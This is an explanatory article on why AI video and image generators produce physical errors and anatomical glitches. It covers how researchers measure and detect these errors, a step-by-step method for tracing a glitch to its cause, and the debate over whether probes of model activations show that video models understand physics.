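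The best video model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473. This average is hard to interpret because it mixes physics with reading and writing. VBVR-Wan2.2, an open model, scored 0.923 for reproducing the numbers, 0.001 for the formula and 0.201 for the motion. The formula task has four options, so a random choice written legibly would be right a quarter of the time. A score near zero therefore suggests the model could not produce a written answer in the required form, partly because of the lettering problem. The motion score is more useful here, and Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5 did even worse on it, at 0.149 and 0.155.

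Both of those models scored higher on simulated scenes than on real ones (0.310 against 0.224 for Wan2.2). The comparison is rough because the simulated and real scenes had different mixes of problem types, but it suggests that an artificial look alone doesn't explain why video models fail such tests.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also examines requested values, using ten models and everyday objects such as books, cans and boxes. The models generated 4,000 clips from 100 simulated cases, each with four styles of prompt. To recover a value from a clip, the study reruns the original scene in the simulator with different gravities, frictions or starting speeds until the motion matches. For correct videos, this method gives errors between 1.1 and 3.6 per cent.

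The lowest errors for any generator were 73.5 per cent for gravity, 68.7 per cent for friction and 53.5 per cent for initial speed. These figures come from the tenth of the results in which the motion determined the value most clearly, and Li and colleagues count unmeasurable clips as 100 per cent errors. MiniMax-H3, which did best on gravity and friction, produced a gravity of 11.8 for one prompt that specified the Moon's. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for correct videos.

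This supports Khanbayov and Kurban's finding that the request barely affects the motion, which is the part of their result that matters most to a user. It can't confirm the role of the seed, because Li and colleagues used a single seed for every clip. Like the other tests, it measures only the finished video, and a network's activations may contain physical quantities that the video does not reflect.

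A second measure in PhysResponse scores outcomes instead of values. In one pair of cases, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower book does not. A model succeeds on a pair only if it gets both outcomes right. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, succeeded in 30.7 or 42.1 per cent of the pairs that could be assessed, depending on the prompt style. Those prompts often described the outcome. When the prompts left the outcome out, the ten models succeeded in 0 to 12 per cent of pairs. Random guessing would succeed in 25 per cent of pairs, and a model unaffected by the stated speed would never succeed, so the stated values seem to have changed the outcome only rarely.

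The two measures often give conflicting results. Of the 2,385 gravity results that Li and colleagues assessed both ways, 929 had a large error in gravity but the right outcome, and 48 had a small error but the wrong outcome. For example, a can may fall off a table at the wrong speed and still land on the floor. Measures of visual similarity are even less reliable. A clip that only repeats the first frame scored better than all ten models on three of these measures.

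### Training on physics

The strongest evidence against a fundamental limit would be a model that learned to follow physical laws after some extra training. One approach, physics post-training, measures the motion in a finished model's clips and rewards the model when the motion is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban mention a December 2025 method by Le and colleagues that bases the reward on gravity recovered from the generated pixels. Khanbayov and Kurban describe such work as dealing with a model's default gravity, not with gravities that a user requests. Correcting the default would still be useful because most of the videos people want are set on Earth.

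PhysResponse includes three models with physics-related or geometric post-training. The table shows their errors and those of the models they started from. It also shows two versions that Li and colleagues trained on their own simulated videos, each with a different style of prompt. Both have an added component that gives the network the numbers in the prompt directly.

| Model | Gravity error (%) | Friction error (%) | Speed error (%) |
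|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, starting point | 94.9 | 130.3 | 85.8 |
| PhysRVG | 140.3 | 77.7 | 93.4 |
| VideoGPA | 86.5 | 101.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on PhysResponse, standard prompts | 69.1 | 70.6 | 45.6 |
| Trained on PhysResponse, detailed prompts | 69.1 | 87.6 | 67.3 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, starting point | 88.9 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| PhysAlign | 93.5 | 74.4 | 63.1 |

The three existing methods improved some values and made others worse. PhysRVG's objects barely moved. Expecting more from these methods may be unfair, since their developers wanted more realistic motion and did not necessarily train the models to follow a number in a prompt.

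Training on PhysResponse reduced all three errors. Li and colleagues trained the model on 16 kinds of interaction, and the improvement extended to four others. For those four, the gravity error fell from 140.3 per cent to between 39.8 and 68.6 per cent, and the speed error from 93.1 per cent to between 13.0 and 16.4 per cent. Both versions also had lower errors for gravity and for friction on ramps when tested on real videos from another collection. These substantial gains show that much of the failure in ordinary generators comes from training data that rarely connect a stated value with a visible motion.

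The gains did not always make the events more accurate. The version trained on standard prompts improved on every measure of outcomes, but the one trained on detailed prompts got fewer pairs right than before when tested on detailed prompts (4.8 per cent, down from 8.3).

Li and colleagues point out that the four new kinds of interaction contained no new objects and no values outside the trained ranges. They are therefore closer to Kang and colleagues' combination tests, in which more varied training also helped a great deal, than to the tests with balls that moved faster than any in training. A test of whether the model had learned a law of gravity would have to request values outside the range in its training videos, which was 1.62 to 24 metres per second squared. For most users, though, a model that followed requests throughout that range would be good enough, even if nothing it learned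 applied outside it.

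## How glitches are detected and traced to a cause

A program can calculate gravity from the pixels of a falling ball and compare it with the value in the prompt. It can't check for a third leg this way, because no formula describes a correct body. Detecting a third leg takes either a warning sign inside the generator or a judge who looks at the result. Finding out why the leg appeared takes further experiments.

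### Warning signs during generation

The denoiser's estimates of the clean image normally settle down well before sampling ends, but they keep moving if the sample is caught between two clusters. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a measure called trajectory variance, which for a window of N steps is

V = (1/N) · Σ (x̂_i − x̄)²

Here x̂_i is the estimate of the clean value at step i, and x̄ is the average of the estimates in the window. Suppose the data form clusters at 1 and 2. A sample with successive estimates of 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00 has a variance of 0.00005. One with estimates of 1.3, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.6 has a variance of 0.025, 500 times as high. A filter can discard every sample whose variance is above some threshold.

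Aithal and colleagues used the variance over the last 15 steps to remove 95 per cent of the impossible samples on one-dimensional clusters while keeping 98 per cent of the good ones. The figures were 96 and 95 per cent on the two-dimensional grid, and both were 95 per cent on Simple Shapes. For the shapes, however, they measured the variance between noise levels 850 and 700 out of 1,000, when the layout is still forming. They had found the flattened jumps between clusters mainly at the last 20 levels. The measure may therefore detect an undecided layout in the shapes, which local processing could also cause, rather than the late flattening.

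Faulty hands were harder to filter out. The researchers labelled about 130 generated hands, 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. The filter removed 80 per cent of the faulty hands and kept 81 per cent of the good ones. With only 40 faulty hands in the sample, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. The filter's usefulness also depends on how common faults are. If 50 hands in 1,000 were faulty, it would discard 40 of them along with about 180 good ones. That is acceptable when the generator can try again, but if the filter were used as an alarm, about four in five of its alerts would be false.

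*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* tested trajectory variance on other images and compared it with two alternatives. The first changes the starting noise slightly 32 times and measures how much the finished picture varies. The second, local intrinsic dimension, is the number of independent directions in which a picture can change and still be one the model would generate.

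The denoiser itself can estimate this number. The researchers add a little noise to a finished picture, have the network predict the noise, and add up the squared errors over all pixels:

dimension ≈ average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²

where ε is the added noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and ε̂ is the prediction. If the noise pushes the picture in a direction that makes it look wrong, the network can recognise the push as noise, and the error is close to zero. If the noise only brightens the skin a little, the result is another valid picture. The network can't tell that anything was added, so this direction contributes an average error of 1. A hand that can vary only in brightness, position and the spread of its fingers would have a total error of about 3. If the network has also learned a spurious direction in which an extra finger grows, the total rises to about 4.

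Local intrinsic dimension was the best of the three measures at separating faulty from correct hands in a set of 128 generated hands, although the other two also did well. The table shows the results for four other kinds of image. Each value is the probability that the measure is higher for a randomly chosen faulty image than for a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Images | Trajectory variance | Variation after small changes to the noise | Local intrinsic dimension |
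|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

None of the measures would be much use as a filter for faces. The result for trajectory variance on shapes is more surprising, because a filter that removes 95 per cent of the faulty images and keeps 95 per cent of the good ones must score at least 0.90 on this scale. The two studies used different networks, sampling schedules and definitions of a faulty image, which may explain the gap. Even so, how well trajectory variance works on toy data evidently depends on the experimental setup.

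The researchers also built a correction that lowers the intrinsic dimension late in sampling, and tested it on Stable Diffusion XL with a prompt chosen because it often produced malformed hands. Among 64 images per method, the share with faults fell from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent, but no single setting worked for every image. They suggest that an elaborate background can raise the intrinsic dimension just as an extra finger does, so the same value can come from a fault in one image and a detailed background in another. For the same reason, no fixed threshold for detecting faults would work for every image.

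In *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) measure how much a picture depends on the network's exact weights. A finite training set leaves some weights loosely determined, so many slightly different networks would fit the data about equally well. If these networks all generate much the same picture from the same noise, the training data largely determined it, whereas differences between their pictures mean that part of the picture is arbitrary.

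Training many networks would cost too much, so Jazbec and colleagues vary only the weights in the last layer. They treat each of these weights as a bell curve around its trained value, wider where a change in the weight hardly affects the training error. They draw five sets of weights, run each from the same starting noise, and pass the pictures through CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers, or features, that reflect its content. If v_j is the variance of feature j across the pictures, the uncertainty is

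u = ½ · Σ log(v_j + σ²) + constant

where σ is a small fixed number. Comparing features instead of pixels is essential. When the researchers compared pixels, the measure reacted mostly to cluttered backgrounds.

Researchers generated 12,000 pictures from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. This lowered FID to 7.89, from 9.46 for a random selection. The better of two earlier uncertainty methods reached 9.16. The 25 most uncertain pictures were full of defects, and it was often hard to tell what they showed. The method needs 250 runs of the network per picture on top of the usual 50, but on another model, a version with only 25 extra runs kept most of the benefit.

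This method may mostly catch pictures that are completely incoherent. All the versions of the network share every layer except the last, so they could easily all produce the same sixth finger. Reversions, such as an ordinary panda drawn in place of a blue one, would be even harder to catch. The pictures with the lowest uncertainty were textbook views of their subjects, and the ordinary panda would probably be among them.

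### Judging the finished picture or clip

As with autoguidance, the improvement in FID doesn't show how many malformed bodies the method removed. To calculate FID, a program passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through a network trained to sort photographs into categories. It then compares the features that the network computes for the two sets:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

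μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, the two Σ terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and responds to the number of fingers. If 10 per cent of the generated pictures have a sixth finger, and this raises the feature by 0.5 in those pictures, the average rises by 0.05 and FID by less than 0.003. If every picture has slightly wrong colours that shift 100 features by 0.1 each, FID rises by 1, nearly 400 times as much, although the colour error is harmless. The network that computes the features was also trained to recognise categories, so the features may change little when a hand has a sixth finger but is still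 clearly a hand.

The correction in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* reduced the share of malformed hands from 29.3 to 9.0 per cent, while FID got slightly worse, from 16.3 to 16.6. With a flow-matching model, the share fell from 43.8 to 7.8 per cent, while FID barely changed, from 18.8 to 18.9. The finger counts of Fu and colleagues were also only weakly related to such quality scores. FID does reflect some glitches, however. On Simple Shapes, where an extra shape changes a large part of a very plain picture, the same correction improved both the error rate and FID.

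FID also describes a whole set of pictures, so it can't be used to identify the faulty ones. To do that, researchers need examples that people have marked. *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 3,254 generated clips with the damaged areas outlined. An annotator clicks on the damage in one frame, a program traces its outline and follows it through the clip, and the annotator corrects the result. Four fifths of the clips have one or two damaged areas, and a few have as many as ten. People are the main subject in 53 per cent of the clips.

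Lin and colleagues then trained three existing programs for outlining objects in videos to find the damage. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted areas and outlines matched the human ones. On 150 broken clips held back for testing, the best program improved from 0.12 to 0.64, and the other two reached 0.54 and 0.63. However, because a text prompt indicated during training whether each clip was broken, the scores are good evidence that a program can learn where the damage is but weak evidence that it can tell a broken clip from a sound one. On sound clips, the scores after training were only between 0.43 and 0.50.

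Outlines also suit some errors better than others. The categories in this collection include clips that don't match their prompt, such as a volcanic eruption instead of a peaceful beach. That clip has no damaged area to outline.

Labelling thousands of clips is expensive, and new generators that make different mistakes may require new labels. To reduce the number of labels needed, *ArtifactLens* uses vision-language models, which are general AI models that answer questions about pictures. The system runs a separate check for each type of fault, such as a deformed hand or a missing arm. It zooms in on each person, shows the model ten labelled examples that resemble the picture, and automatically searches for the question wording that works best. If any check finds a fault, the system flags the picture.

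The study tested this on five collections of generated people. Its main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really faulty) and recall (the share of faulty pictures that the system flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

*ArtifactLens* raised F1 from 0.560 for unaided Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.817, and from 0.217 for unaided GPT-4o to 0.802. The best detector trained specifically for the task reached 0.758, on a collection with 33,000 training pictures. *ArtifactLens* used up to 5,000 labelled pictures for its main results and reached 0.744 with 400.

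These scores look better than they are, because most of the pictures in the collections are faulty. The listed rates are between 65 and 71 per cent. A program that flagged every picture would have perfect recall and a precision equal to the rate of faults, which gives an average F1 of about 0.81. That is almost the same as the best result. The precision and recall of the Gemini version are 0.755 and 0.906, and if about two thirds of the pictures were faulty, it must have flagged roughly three in five of the sound ones. (This is a rough estimate from averages, and the rates may have changed when the researchers removed pictures without people.)

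False alarms are more likely because any single check can flag a picture. If 14 independent checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of faultless pictures, together they flag 51 per cent. Much of the gain in F1 therefore seems to come from making the models more likely to report a fault, which the researchers observe unaided models are biased against doing. This helps when choosing the best of several pictures, but a product in which most pictures are faultless would discard many good ones.

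People don't always agree on what counts as a glitch either. When ten people judged the hands in 600 pictures, their majority vote missed 38 per cent of the faults in the original labels. Much of the disagreement was over hands that were small, blurred or partly hidden. Some apparent detector errors are therefore probably cases on which people would also disagree.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, unaided, found only 43.5 per cent of the faulty pictures in these tests. It was also the judge in *PhyMotion*, so the 2.7 per cent reported there for severe anatomical distortion is quite likely too low, although such distortions should be easier to spot than the average fault.

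Video is harder still for general models, according to *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 vision-language models with 1,100 questions about 1,350 videos. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly told real clips from generated ones 74.0 per cent of the time, compared with 93.6 per cent for human experts. Seven other models all scored exactly 35.6 per cent on the hardest clips, which suggests that they gave nearly every clip the same answer.

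In the second task, the models had to pick the more realistic of two generated clips. The best model was right 53.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the experts were right 86.4 per cent of the time. In the third, the models had to select every visible fault from a list of six. No model got more than 10 per cent of these questions entirely right, while the experts got 80.3 per cent. Choosing options at random would succeed less than 2 per cent of the time, so the best models did better than chance but were still far too inaccurate to diagnose a clip.

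The models missed a paddle passing through the hull of a boat, a fault that takes up only a small part of the frame. They also missed two footballs becoming one and then two again, which a viewer can notice only by comparing frames. Neither larger models nor versions that reason in words before answering were reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at recognising the most realistic fakes (77.2 per cent) than the crudest ones (68.4 per cent), whereas the experts found the realistic ones harder. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models respond to cues other than the faults themselves. If so, a developer who used such a model to reward a generator during training might end up with clips that contain the right cues but still have faults.

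### Tracing a glitch to its cause

None of these detectors shows why a glitch occurred. A third leg can come from a gap between clusters, from the network's limited use of distant parts of the picture, or from an oversized image, and it looks much the same in each case. To narrow down the cause, one can change a single condition at a time and see how often the glitch returns. The sequence of changes below comes from the mechanisms in the earlier sections. Nobody has validated it as a test, so its results are only clues.

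| Change | Likely meaning if the glitch becomes much rarer | Likely meaning if it stays as common |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Chance in the starting noise played a large part | A systematic cause in the request, the settings or the model |
| Lower guidance | The extrapolation overshot | Guidance is not the main cause |
| Trained image size | The picture was outside the trained range of sizes | The size is not to blame |
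| Shorter clip with the same action | The clip was too long for its position codes, or errors had built up | The cause acts from the start |
| Common subject in the same scene | The original subject was too rare or too difficult | The model has a weakness on ordinary material |
| Real frames in place of generated ones | Errors in the model's own earlier frames caused it | The model can't continue this action even from sound frames |

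The first step is to generate outputs with new seeds and measure how often the glitch appears, because every later comparison needs that rate. If 12 of 40 seeds produce the glitch, the true rate could plausibly be between 18 and 45 per cent, so a handful of attempts shows very little. Testing each later change on the same 40 seeds makes the comparisons fairer.

A glitch that appears with some seeds but not others could still come from mode interpolation or from a layout that the early steps left undecided. Comparing a random sampler with a deterministic one at the same number of steps may help to separate these causes, because the fresh noise that the random sampler adds should reduce only mode interpolation. If the random sampler produces fewer glitches, mode interpolation is the likelier cause.

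Lowering guidance can also make a glitch more common, because moderate guidance removes malformed pictures. An increase would mean that guidance had masked a weakness in the denoiser. It is best to try several guidance weights, because the same seed can produce a different composition at each one, and one improved picture may only show an easier pose.

If a second head disappears when the image is generated at the size the model was trained on, the likely cause is the limited receptive field in a convolutional network, or the position codes in a transformer. Fingers are a poor test of this because reducing a picture from 1,024 to 512 pixels on each side leaves a hand with a quarter as many latent cells. The fingers may therefore get worse even if the layout improves.

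The shorter clip has to include the action that went wrong. Otherwise a gymnast's third leg might disappear only because the clip ends before she jumps. If shortening the clip reduces the glitch in a model that generates the whole clip at once, the position codes are the likely cause. If the model works chunk by chunk, the likely cause is accumulated error or the loss of old frames from its cache.

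Replacing the subject is the least precise of these changes because it alters several things at once. A person walking across a gym is a more common sight than a gymnast in mid-flip, but also moves more slowly, stays upright and hides fewer limbs. Testing a common but fast subject, such as a sprinter, helps to separate the effect of rarity from that of speed. If the original result was a reversion rather than a glitch, describing the subject instead of naming it is a better test.

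Real frames can replace generated ones only in a model that continues from earlier frames. The real footage should stop just before the difficult moment, so that the model still has to generate that moment. Wang and colleagues did a similar experiment, running the same network with a clean history and a drifted one. This substitution doesn't test memory, though. If a mug changes colour while out of view, the better test is to keep a frame of the mug in the cache and see whether the right colour returns.

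As an example with invented numbers, suppose an open model generates a 12-second clip chunk by chunk, and a gymnast grows a third leg during a flip in the ninth second. The glitch appears in 28 of 40 clips, each generated from a different seed. Halving the guidance weight leaves 27, so guidance hardly matters. The frames are already the size the model was trained on. Moving the flip into a four-second clip reduces the count to 18, and replacing the generated frames before the take-off with real footage reduces it to 17. These similar drops suggest that damaged earlier frames cause part of the problem. But the flip still goes wrong more than 40 per cent of the time from a nearly clean start.

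Next, the prompt for the 12-second clip is changed to a woman walking, and only 6 of 40 clips have the glitch. With a woman sprinting, 8 do. Accumulated errors alone therefore rarely produce a third leg, and speed doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. The best explanation is that the model handles flips badly and that its own imperfect frames make this worse. Flips may be hard because they are rare in the training data or because the body is upside down and partly hidden, but these tests don't separate the two causes. A count of 18 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 31 to 60 per cent, so small differences between the counts could be due to chance.

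A user of a commercial product can carry out only part of this sequence. Many products don't let users choose the seed or the guidance weight, and some rewrite the prompt before the model receives it, so the model may receive a different prompt each time a user repeats a request. Users can still generate the clip many times, shorten it and change the subject. These tests can show that flips are a particular problem for the product, but not whether the denoiser, the sampler or the rewritten prompt is responsible.

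## What the failures show about understanding

Tracing a gymnast's third leg to the sampler or to the training data doesn't settle whether the generator understands what it depicts. Many viewers conclude that the generator doesn't understand bodies, because they think nothing that understood bodies would draw a gymnast with three legs.

Drawing something badly is weak evidence of not understanding it. Most people know how many fingers a hand has and which way they bend, but few can draw a convincing one. A generator can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about its subject. Stable Diffusion's repeated objects in oversized pictures largely disappeared when He and colleagues enlarged the model's receptive field without retraining it, so missing knowledge about the objects can't explain the repetition.

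### Regularities, information and rules

The conclusion that a video model doesn't understand motion is also vague. It may mean that the model holds no usable information about the scene, such as where a ball is and how fast it is going, or that it doesn't apply general rules to new cases, such as a ball that is faster than any in its training videos. Critics often support both claims by saying that the model has only learned statistical regularities about which images and movements tend to occur together. It has certainly learned those, since its training rewards nothing else, but it could still hold information about the scene and apply general rules.

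Take a ball that moves at constant speed, and let x_t be its position in frame t. Then

x_(t+1) = x_t + (x_t − x_(t−1))

This is both a statistical regularity of the videos and a physical law. The term in brackets is the ball's speed, measured as the distance it covers per frame. A network that predicts the next position well has to work out that speed in some form, even though nobody labels it during training.

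A network doesn't have to learn the full law, however. One that imitates the nearest training example, as Kang and colleagues' networks seemed to, could still correctly compute the speed of an unfamiliar ball. It would then apply the wrong rule to the correct speed, and its videos alone wouldn't show that it had computed the speed.

### The claim that video models simulate the world

OpenAI called its February 2024 report on Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*. This is a stronger claim than that the videos look real, because a simulator has to keep track of a scene and work out what happens next. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, describe a world model as a system that turns what it observes into a state, which contains everything relevant to the scene's future, and then applies dynamics, which turn one state into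 the next:

S_(t+1) = f(S_t, A_t)

For a falling apple, the state S_t includes its height and speed, and A_t is any intervention, such as a hand that catches it. Most video generators have no separate variable for the state and work from the frames themselves, so they can lose the colour of a mug once the frames that showed it have left the cache. But the network could still have a state if it works out the apple's height and speed from the frames each time and holds them in its activations.

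Wang and colleagues also point out that prompts make success hard to interpret. If the prompt says that the apple falls, the model may be following the words rather than modeling the physics. In PhysResponse, models rarely got paired outcomes right when the prompts didn't describe them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to the simulator claim by pointing to Sora's physical errors as a sign that it lacks a proper model of the world. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argued that even realistic video wouldn't demonstrate understanding. He favours models that predict the hidden parts of a video as an abstract summary instead of as pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tested this approach in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. Their model, V-JEPA, could tell possible events from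 impossible ones, whereas models that predicted pixels stayed closer to chance.

LeCun's objection is easier to defend than Marcus's because it requires only that a model could produce realistic video without understanding. Marcus's argument requires that the errors result from a missing world model and not from, say, the sampler.

### Mazes as a test of reasoning

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report that Google's Veo 3 can solve many visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. They gave the model an image as the first frame and a written instruction, but no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"), and treated the eight-second video it generated as the answer. In one task, a red circle had to slide along the white path of a maze to a green circle.

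The study covers 18,384 videos. In five-by-five mazes, where a program checked that the circle crossed no walls, Veo 3 found a valid route within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time. Veo 2, released a few months earlier, did so 14 per cent of the time.

Allowing ten attempts makes a high success rate easier to reach. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model with a 14 per cent chance of solving a maze on each attempt would solve about 78 per cent of them within ten attempts, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ is about 0.78. If some mazes were much easier than others, the average rate for a single attempt would be higher. Even 14 per cent needs an explanation, though, because a circle that moved at random would hardly ever reach the goal without crossing a wall.

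The evidence for many of the other tasks is weaker. For 62 of them, the researchers generated 12 videos each, judged the results themselves, and took even one success as a sign that the model has the ability. This is reasonable only if lucky successes are very rare. In a task with three possible answers, blind guessing would produce at least one correct video out of 12 more than 99 per cent of the time.

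In a separate test of visual analogies, Veo 3 had to take a change made to one object and apply it to a new one. It could do this for changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected by chance. A score below chance means that the model consistently makes the same kind of mistake. Perhaps it tends to leave the object unturned.

Some of the successes may be due to a language model rather than the video model. Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt first, and Wiedemer and colleagues say that this step probably produced the solution to a Sudoku, for example. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone, so the video model probably contributed something essential to those tasks.

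*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, with six videos for each case, and concluded that the model is "not yet reliable" as a reasoner on its own. Veo 3 sometimes followed a short, simple path correctly, but it failed almost every time on long routes with many branches. In one task, it drifted towards an eye-catching square in the centre instead of following the instructed steps. When it had to fold flat shapes into solids, the surfaces often passed through one another. Experts picked the cases by hand, so the failure rates don't describe visual reasoning in general.

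The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long route, so we can't tell from failures on long routes alone whether the model never learned that walls block the way or learned it but applies it unreliably. The drift towards the central square is more informative because it suggests that something other than the rule determined the movement. Both studies tested 2025 models, and later ones may well do better.

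### Reading a scene from the activations

Tests of finished videos can't show what information the network held while it made them. For that, researchers use a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity, such as depth or velocity, from a network's internal activations. Most probes are linear:

q̂ = w·h + b

Here h is a list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't compute much itself. In *Beyond surface statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used linear probes to read the depth of a scene from an image generator's activations. The generator had learned from flat pictures, so this was early evidence that a diffusion model can hold information about a scene beyond patterns of colour.

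In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of physics in three open video models (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B). They used matched clips of possible and impossible events. In an impossible clip, an object might vanish or change shape. They encoded each clip and ran the sampler backwards from the clip to noise, recording the model's activations. They then tested whether a probe could use these activations to classify each clip, on its own, as possible or impossible.

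For WAN, the probe was right 81.27 per cent of the time, averaged over the network's layers and two sets of clips, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A version of V-JEPA 2, a newer model of the kind that LeCun favours, reached 71.36 per cent. Averaging over layers penalises a network that concentrates the information in a few of them, so these scores don't settle which approach is better. Another 2026 comparison, by Punzo and colleagues, placed V-JEPA first. But a model trained to generate pixels through a compressed latent evidently contains information about whether an event is possible.

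The researchers also used simulated balls from Kang and colleagues' experiments. They could recover a ball's starting position almost perfectly from the activations of all three models. R² for its starting velocity was between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied larger models and more quantities. They simulated 200 clips each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight, added noise, and ran each network once on the noisy clips. The probe read only the activations of the patches around the balls. The table shows R² when signal and noise are equally strong. In each cell, the first number is for the probe on the network's activations and the second is for a similar probe on its input.

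| Quantity | Wan 2.1 (14B) | CogVideoX-1.5 (5B) | Open-Sora 2.0 (11B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.78 |
| Gravity acting on a ball in flight | 0.92 / 0.27 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.30 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 / 0.26 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Total momentum of colliding balls | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Angle at which two balls approach | 0.54 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.05 |

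The gravity row is the most interesting because no single frame can reveal an acceleration. A probe recovered gravity from the activations for a single latent frame with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with at most 0.12 from the latent frame itself. The network must have taken the information from other frames and stored it next to the ball. A network that only assembled patch mosaics frame by frame could not have done so. The simulated gravity was also only 0.14 to 0.26 metres per second squared, less than a thirtieth of the Earth's, and few ordinary videos show anything falling so slowly.

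To check that the probes hadn't just learned the look of one scene, Kneifl and colleagues tested them on clips with a different floor, a soda can in place of the ball, a new camera angle or more balls. The predictions were often far off at first, but they still tended to rise and fall with the true values. After the researchers used ten clips from the new scene to correct the scale and offset, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX. It was only 0.30 for Open-Sora, although its probes had worked well on the original scenes. A high score on familiar clips therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on new scenes.

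### Whether the models know more than they show

Esmati and colleagues conclude that video models "know more than they show". Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, argues that comparing probes on a model's activations with probes on its output doesn't establish this. A diffusion model computes its estimate of the clean video from its activations. If a probe does better on the activations than on the output, the output may still contain the same information in a form that is harder to read.

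He therefore proposes a control in which researchers read the model's own clean estimate with a method as flexible and carefully tuned as the probe, then measure how much the activations add. He tried this on models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human figure. These models output joint positions, from which a program can calculate exactly whether the figure is balanced or how fast it falls.

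The apparent evidence of hidden knowledge in the first results disappeared with better readouts. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the balance of the final movement with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the clean estimate. With more flexible, carefully tuned readouts, the estimate reached 0.89 and the layer 0.86. Combining the two did no better than the estimate alone.

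The exception was how fast a jumping figure falls. The activations raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43, but this gain had almost disappeared by 60 per cent of the way through denoising. Until then, the network held information that its estimate did not yet show. Ghorbani tested small motion models, not video generators, so the comparison could turn out differently for Wan or CogVideoX.

He also re-examined Esmati and colleagues' claim that the network constructs information about impossible events that is missing from its input. They base this claim on a linear probe that did no better than chance on the clean latent video. But a network can't create information about a clip from nothing. If the activations contain the information that a ball vanished, the latent and the prompt must contain it too, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't use.

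A simplified scene shows how this can happen. Let a be 1 if a ball is visible in the first half of a clip and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the same for the second half. In the possible clips, the ball is there throughout (1, 1) or never there (0, 0). In the impossible ones, it vanishes (1, 0) or appears from nowhere (0, 1). A linear probe gives each clip the score w₁a + w₂b. The two possible clips score w₁ + w₂ and 0, and the two impossible ones score w₁ and w₂. Both pairs of scores have the same average, so no choice of weights can put all the possible clips on one side of a threshold and all the impossible ones on the other. The size of the change, |a − b|, does separate them, because it is 0 for both possible clips and 1 for both impossible ones.

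On real test clips, Ghorbani divided the latent frames into a coarse grid and measured how much each cell changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. A linear probe on these numbers picked the possible clip from a matched pair 78 per cent of the time. It managed only 62 per cent when classifying clips one at a time, so the network may still make the information far easier to use.

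The gravity results in the table need similar caution. For quantities that stay constant throughout a clip, Kneifl and colleagues averaged both the activations and the input over time before probing them. Acceleration depends on the order of the frames, which averaging the input discards. The low scores for the input therefore show that the network has converted information about gravity into a form that survives averaging, not that the input lacks this information. This is still an achievement, because later layers can only use information that they can extract.

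### What steering adds

A quantity can be easy to read from a network's activations without affecting the output. Suppose a network stores a ball's speed in one activation and the scene's brightness in another, but its later layers use only the brightness. A probe would recover the speed perfectly, yet changing the activation that stores it would not change the video.

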